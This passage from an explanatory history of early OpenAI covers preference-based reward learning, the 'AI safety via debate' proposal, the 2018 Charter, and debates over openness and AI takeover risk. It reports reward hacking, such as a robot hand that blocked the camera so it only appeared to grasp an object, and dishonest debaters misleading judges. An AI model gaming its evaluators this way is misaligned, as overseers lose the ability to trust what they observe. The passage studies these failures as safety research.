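In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the hand-written score with one learned from people's judgements. OpenAI worked on the project with DeepMind, the laboratory its founders had been anxious to catch up with. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that safety research had to be open and collaborative for good practices to spread.

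The method repeats three steps, which run at the same time:

1. The program acts in a game or simulation, at first more or less at random. The researchers cut short clips from what it does, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one. They can also call it a tie or say that they can't compare them.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by assigning a reward to each moment of a clip. The program then trains to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can, which produces new behaviour for people to compare.

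The reward model turns its scores into a prediction with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) ÷ (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here *a* is the total reward the model assigns to clip A, *b* is the total for clip B, and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose the model gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the predicted chance that a person will choose A is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, as it does with the Elo ratings of two chess players.

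Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If they pick B, it is 1.31, and the model shifts further towards rewarding what happened in B. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time. This lowers the 73 per cent to 71 and limits the probability the model can give to any choice to 95 per cent.

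To save effort, they trained several reward models and asked people mostly about pairs on which the models' predictions differed. This was a rough way of finding informative questions, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

The best-known result was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it took about 900 comparisons of clips and less than an hour of a person's time, while the program accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. The team had also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip. The researchers judged the clips themselves, so the result doesn't show how well the method works with ordinary users.

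They tested that separately on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the program and used only to measure the results. Most of the people comparing were contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of the task. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a program trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the score itself, though its progress was less steady. On one task, human comparisons worked better than comparisons generated from the score, apparently because the contractors were told to favour a robot that stood upright.

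Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, the program did better than one trained on the real score with a standard algorithm. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, whereas a program relying on the score had to overtake by luck before it learned anything. But the program trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. In Breakout and Space Invaders it improved a lot but did worse than the one trained on the score, even when a computer with access to the score made the comparisons perfectly. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences between games don't mean much.

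Two of the failures again involved reward hacking. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, one Pong program learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless identical rallies. They concluded that people had to keep giving feedback as the behaviour changed. In another experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. This solved the problem for that task, but it depended on somebody noticing the problem first.

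Christiano and colleagues cited more than a decade of earlier work on learning from comparisons. They made the method cheap enough to use on much more complicated tasks. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the program did, and 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost $25. Because the two costs were already similar, the researchers saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of comparisons further.

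### Two AIs and a judge

A person with a better view could spot the robot hand's trick, but Irving was interested in tasks too complicated for a better view to be enough, such as checking a proof thousands of pages long. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Each system gives an answer, and the two take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and that system wins while the other loses.

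One of their examples is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob points out that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know every fact about both places, because each debater has a reason to bring up the fact that most hurts the other's case. This depends on the paper's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

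Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge with limited time who can only check a proposed answer can handle problems in the class NP. If the same judge watches a debate between perfect players, the judge can handle problems in the larger class PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

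For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a billion and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. She splits that half again, and after about 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and test whether one number is prime. The mathematics is sound, but it assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake, so it can't show that debate works with people.

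In their one full experiment, which involved no people or language, the judge was a neural network that tried to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They could choose which pixels to show but could not falsify them.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change its story | Debate, liar must commit to one digit |
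|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The percentages show how often the right digit won. Making the liar commit to one wrong digit in advance accounted for about two-thirds of the gain with four pixels and about half with six. The comparison with the judge alone slightly favors debate, because the judge alone had to choose among ten digits instead of two. But the researchers counted an image as a win for the honest player only if the right digit beat all nine possible lies. Most successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. An honest player could have refuted many of these by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules allowed players to show only inked pixels.

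The team also built a website where people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with each debater allowed to reveal one pixel. In informal games, the honest player usually won. The researchers acknowledged that this showed little about harder questions, and worried that judges might stick to what they already believed. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) addressed a similar concern eight years later.

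Irving later hired Beth Barnes to test debate with people arguing about physics problems. In a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said she found and fixed several weaknesses but got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could give an argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a flaw somewhere, which was not very persuasive. Irving said there was still no good solution. Researchers have kept working on debate, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) made it the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

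### The Charter

OpenAI published a Charter of principles for pursuing AGI in April 2018, two months after Musk left the board and a month before the debate paper. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that it would do the research needed to make AGI safe. It also expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons, as Sutskever had suggested privately in 2016.

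In its most unusual commitment, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

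This would have been remarkable for a laboratory to do, but the wording left OpenAI a lot of freedom. The Charter doesn't name anyone to decide whether a rival shares the right values or to estimate its chances of building AGI. It also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because OpenAI believed safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. A laboratory trying to lead the field would have reason to doubt that a competitor was closer to AGI or careful enough. The goal of building AGI itself attracted attention at the time. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) led with OpenAI's plan to build machines with real intelligence.

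When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in March 2019, it described its promise to step aside as a willingness to merge with a value-aligned organisation, even if investors received nothing. Its April 2026 principles no longer mention stepping aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The 2018 Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

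### What became of the work and the people

Preference training had far more practical influence than debate. It became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and was the technique behind ChatGPT, as Outcome School's *What is Deep RL from Human Preferences?* explains. For ChatGPT, people compared written answers instead of clips of a robot. Amodei calls himself a co-inventor of the technique on his website, while the Dwarkesh Podcast introduced Christiano as the person who led its invention. Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper, which supports the podcast's version, but the paper had six authors at two laboratories.

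Amodei became OpenAI's vice president of research and led the development of its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) announced his departure that December. In Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, his sister Daniela recalled that he and six others from OpenAI started Anthropic early in 2021. Clark, Brown and Olah were among the founders. Amodei is now chief executive of Anthropic, which competes directly with OpenAI. Christiano went on to run the Alignment Research Center, which worked with the large laboratories on testing for dangerous models. Irving moved to DeepMind, then became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and has since co-founded Resolution, a research organisation.

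Irving says that he and Amodei already disagreed in 2018 or 2019 about how far this kind of training could go, and that they sketched their positions on a blackboard. In his account, Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving thought that superhuman systems would face situations unlike anything in their training, and that nobody could be confident how they would act. He points to Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022, which had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions, but readily wrote racist poems after the team trained it to write poetry.

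## How was OpenAI tied to the Bay Area's AI researchers, rationalists and effective altruists?

OpenAI's first ties were to Y Combinator and to AI researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Amodei and Christiano were its closest links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. In the Bay Area, the movement overlapped with the rationalist community, a network centred on the forum LessWrong, whose members care about reasoning well and were early to worry about advanced AI.

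### Colleagues, members and readers

Y Combinator was at first almost OpenAI's parent. The emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that Brockman's first recruits got their offer letters from YC Research, the incubator's nonprofit arm. They also got a stake in YC startups, formally as payment for advising YC. Altman brought in YC's general counsel for the legal details, and Brockman referred anyone who needed a visa to a YC employee. Musk complained that combining a nonprofit salary with YC stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". The founders took YC's name off the project before the launch but kept the stock.

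OpenAI's tie to Berkeley was academic. Schulman did his doctorate there under Abbeel, who later joined him at OpenAI. They worked on reinforcement learning and robots, and their interest in AI was independent of the rationalists. Christiano, another Berkeley student, belonged to both the academic and rationalist communities.

MIRI is also in Berkeley but is not part of the university. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started LessWrong, co-founded it. Its documented links to OpenAI in these years are weak. It reported Christiano's internship in its newsletter and later received money from the same funder.

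Several founders had read the rationalists' favourite authors but did not belong to their circle. On his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that Musk, Altman and Thiel were among the people at OpenAI who had read Nick Bostrom. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI far more capable than people could escape human control. Musk and Altman took this danger seriously, but their plan for addressing it alarmed many of the people who had worried about it longest.

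### Would widely shared AI be safer?

Musk and Altman described their remedy in a December 2015 interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Alexander quoted at length. Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a few, especially if each was an extension of somebody's will. Levy asked whether this would help a Dr Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and together can contain those who aren't, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He said nothing could counteract a single hugely powerful AI if it went wrong or Dr Evil got hold of it. He promised that anything OpenAI developed would be "available to everyone".

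For this to work, the AIs have to be roughly equal in power and people have to be able to control them. Alexander doubted both conditions. He replaced Dr Evil with two rival developers, Dr Good and Dr Amoral. Dr Good spends years testing his AI, while Dr Amoral doesn't bother and so works faster. Dr Good can win only if the best researchers join him. But if he publishes as he goes, Dr Amoral can download the work, skip the tests and switch the system on.

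Alexander worried most about a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it in something like a month. A balance of power would have no time to form, and tests on the weaker system would reveal little about the stronger one. He noted that evolution took about 20 million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but people needed only tens of thousands more to build nuclear weapons. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because much of the progress from spears to nuclear weapons came from accumulated knowledge, not better brains. He did accept that OpenAI's plan made sense if progress was slow and control was easy.

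He also thought the founders exaggerated the danger of monopoly, because governments could regulate a company or break it up. Even if Google did take over the world, he would prefer that to human extinction. Musk and Altman could hardly see a Google takeover as the lesser evil, since they had started OpenAI largely to prevent one.

Alexander's story doesn't explain how Dr Amoral gets a big enough computer. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. He wanted public opinion to turn against large, secret AI projects. If he was right about computing, publishing code would not let just anyone build a dangerous AI, but it would still help a rich and careless organisation.

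Bostrom's paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* treated openness as several policies that a laboratory could adopt separately. It was circulating by August 2016 and came out in a journal the following year.

| What a laboratory shares | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|
| Safety techniques and analysis of risks | Good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else |
| Goals, plans and how the laboratory is run | Generally good, because it builds trust |
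| What its systems can do and what it expects next | Mixed: society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Scientific findings and source code | Good in the near term, but risky close to advanced AI |

His main worry about sharing science and code was that it would narrow the gap between competitors. If making an AI safe took six months of extra work after everything else was finished, a laboratory a year ahead could do the work and still be first, but one a month ahead would have to skip it or lose the lead. A laboratory with a small lead would face the same choice if the safe version ran a hundred times more slowly. Having more laboratories near the front would also make it more likely that at least one went ahead without safeguards.

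Bostrom agreed with Musk that a closer race made it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. But he didn't think that having many AIs would necessarily protect people from AIs controlled by others. Systems built from the same published code might all have the same flaw. He also pointed out that competition among many humans had done little to protect the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them.

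He also gave a good reason for letting outsiders in. Developers get much more feedback on whether a system works than on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Outside researchers might catch their mistakes, and might care more about safety for its own sake.

Specialists did not all agree with him. In August 2016, Krakovna wrote in *Clopen AI* that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that the fear of concentrating the power to create AGI was justified.

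Later events at OpenAI fit Bostrom's analysis better than Altman's promise. Bostrom had predicted that if everyone had the same algorithms, computing power and data would decide who was ahead. In July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run obstacle courses. Google also had far more graphics chips than OpenAI. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, told Musk that OpenAI's open research might be making things worse, because Google could easily copy any advance and use it on a larger scale.

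### What the founders planned to keep back

Alexander ended his essay hoping that OpenAI's leaders had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. Altman had proposed one to Musk four weeks earlier. Under his draft rules, OpenAI would need the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, and its employment contracts would mention this requirement. As early as June 2015 he had expected "an ongoing conversation" about what to open-source, so his promise to Levy was much broader than his plan.

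When Hassabis complained to Musk in January 2016, he included a link to Alexander's essay. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and within an hour Sutskever had summarised the argument accurately and accepted much of it. He agreed that open-sourcing everything could help "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. In the same exchange, he suggested sharing less as AGI came closer, and Musk agreed. OpenAI (2024) published the emails to show that Musk had never understood the mission as a promise to open-source AGI. They do show this, but they also show that both men were less committed to openness than their public statements suggested.

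Brockman was more candid that March, when a *Wired* fact-checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He drafted a reply saying that doing so was the best approach in the short term, but that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He said OpenAI would give away the benefits in every case. He still thought many agents of similar ability could keep a bad one in check, but wrote that he "wouldn't claim we have all the answers".

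By April 2018 the Charter included this reservation, and it said OpenAI expected sharing work on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This is close to Bostrom's advice, but it has the weakness he identified in starting open and closing later, which is that a laboratory free to stop sharing whenever it likes cannot credibly promise to share the final result. Bostrom's reasoning was known inside OpenAI because Christiano had commented on his paper, but the founders had reached a similar position before the paper appeared.

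Altman later gave a different reason for openness. In an October 2022 email quoted by Willison (2026), he told the board that OpenAI should release a small language model that people could run at home. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding.

### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

When OpenAI launched, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, disagreed with its emphasis on distributing AI widely. By March 2017 Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement, and it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year. Open Philanthropy's main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, one of the five people in Altman's original plan, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

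OpenAI had asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger arrangement, in which OpenAI could spend the money on anything and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He would also press for detailed analysis of future policy problems and for good basic research.

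Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the work its money paid for. Its staff thought that a few leading laboratories would decide whether safety research became respectable and whether there were good jobs in it. They considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates. They reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. They also said they found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead and wanted to be close enough to react.

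Open Philanthropy disclosed unusually personal ties to OpenAI. Amodei and Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. These ties matter because one of the main reasons for the grant was Open Philanthropy's ranking of OpenAI and DeepMind, which it based largely on its technical advisers' views. Its staff had also consulted other laboratories and safety groups, and many outsiders would have given the same ranking in 2017.

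The grant was a large part of OpenAI's income. One year's payment nearly matched OpenAI's total spending in 2016. The full $30 million was about four-fifths as much as Musk gave in total, and made up a little under a quarter of the charitable contributions OpenAI reported for 2016 to 2020. Even with the grant, OpenAI relied on Reid Hoffman to cover salaries and running costs when Musk withheld his funding during the negotiations of late 2017.

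Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant of $3.75 million to MIRI that October, also over three years. MIRI got an eighth as much as OpenAI, though it had worked on the problem for much longer.

### Did supporting OpenAI help?

Some rationalists thought Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was a mistake. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017) pointed out that the grant was only 3 per cent of the billion dollars OpenAI had announced. If OpenAI hardly needed the money, he argued, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He expected that in a year's time, people deciding where to give would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and assume that the experts approved.

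Readers objected in the comments. One, a friend of someone closely connected to both organisations, replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it didn't need anybody's approval. Another pointed out that the billion dollars had been pledged, not received. Accounts OpenAI has since released show that the second reader was right and that the 3 per cent figure was badly misleading.

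Benjamin Hoffman objected to the grant even if the money did matter, because Open Philanthropy would then be helping to expand a laboratory that he thought increased the danger from AI. The LessWrong post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that, however dangerous DeepMind was on its own, a credible competitor gave it a reason to hurry. It also argued that OpenAI, by publishing its results, made it easier for further competitors to appear, some of whom might not care about safety at all.

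There is good evidence that OpenAI, at least, was racing DeepMind. When Musk approved higher pay in February 2016, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". The two laboratories still worked together on safety, through research on learning from human preferences. It is harder to say how much Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant contributed to the race, because OpenAI already existed and had other rich supporters. Without the grant, OpenAI might have grown more slowly, or it might have turned to investors sooner, with nobody from Open Philanthropy on its board.

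The case for the grant therefore depends on what Karnofsky achieved with his seat. He appears most clearly in the released emails in September 2017, when the founders were trying to create a for-profit company. Shivon Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan and might offer much more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, though Karnofsky had not firmly committed. The founders dropped the plan that week, but mainly because their talks with Musk had collapsed.

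Karnofsky's position became stronger when Musk resigned in February 2018. OpenAI then listed four directors, and Karnofsky was the only one who had not helped found the laboratory. He was still a director in March 2019, when OpenAI created its capped-profit company, so his earlier objection either failed or gave way to a compromise he could accept. The nonprofit's board kept control of the new company, and only directors without a financial stake could vote where investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Karnofsky might have asked for protections like these, but the emails don't show who proposed them.

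Safety researchers also had some influence without a board seat. In January 2018 Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about selling a cryptocurrency, and that he wanted the staff's agreement before going further. Musk rejected the idea ten days later, so it is not known whether the team's objections would have been enough to stop the sale. In the same month Brockman wrote that OpenAI must put more effort into controlling AI because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", which plainly reflected the argument about the dangers of an AI race. In the same email he proposed a massive data centre and rapid hiring, and predicted that OpenAI would solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", in three years.
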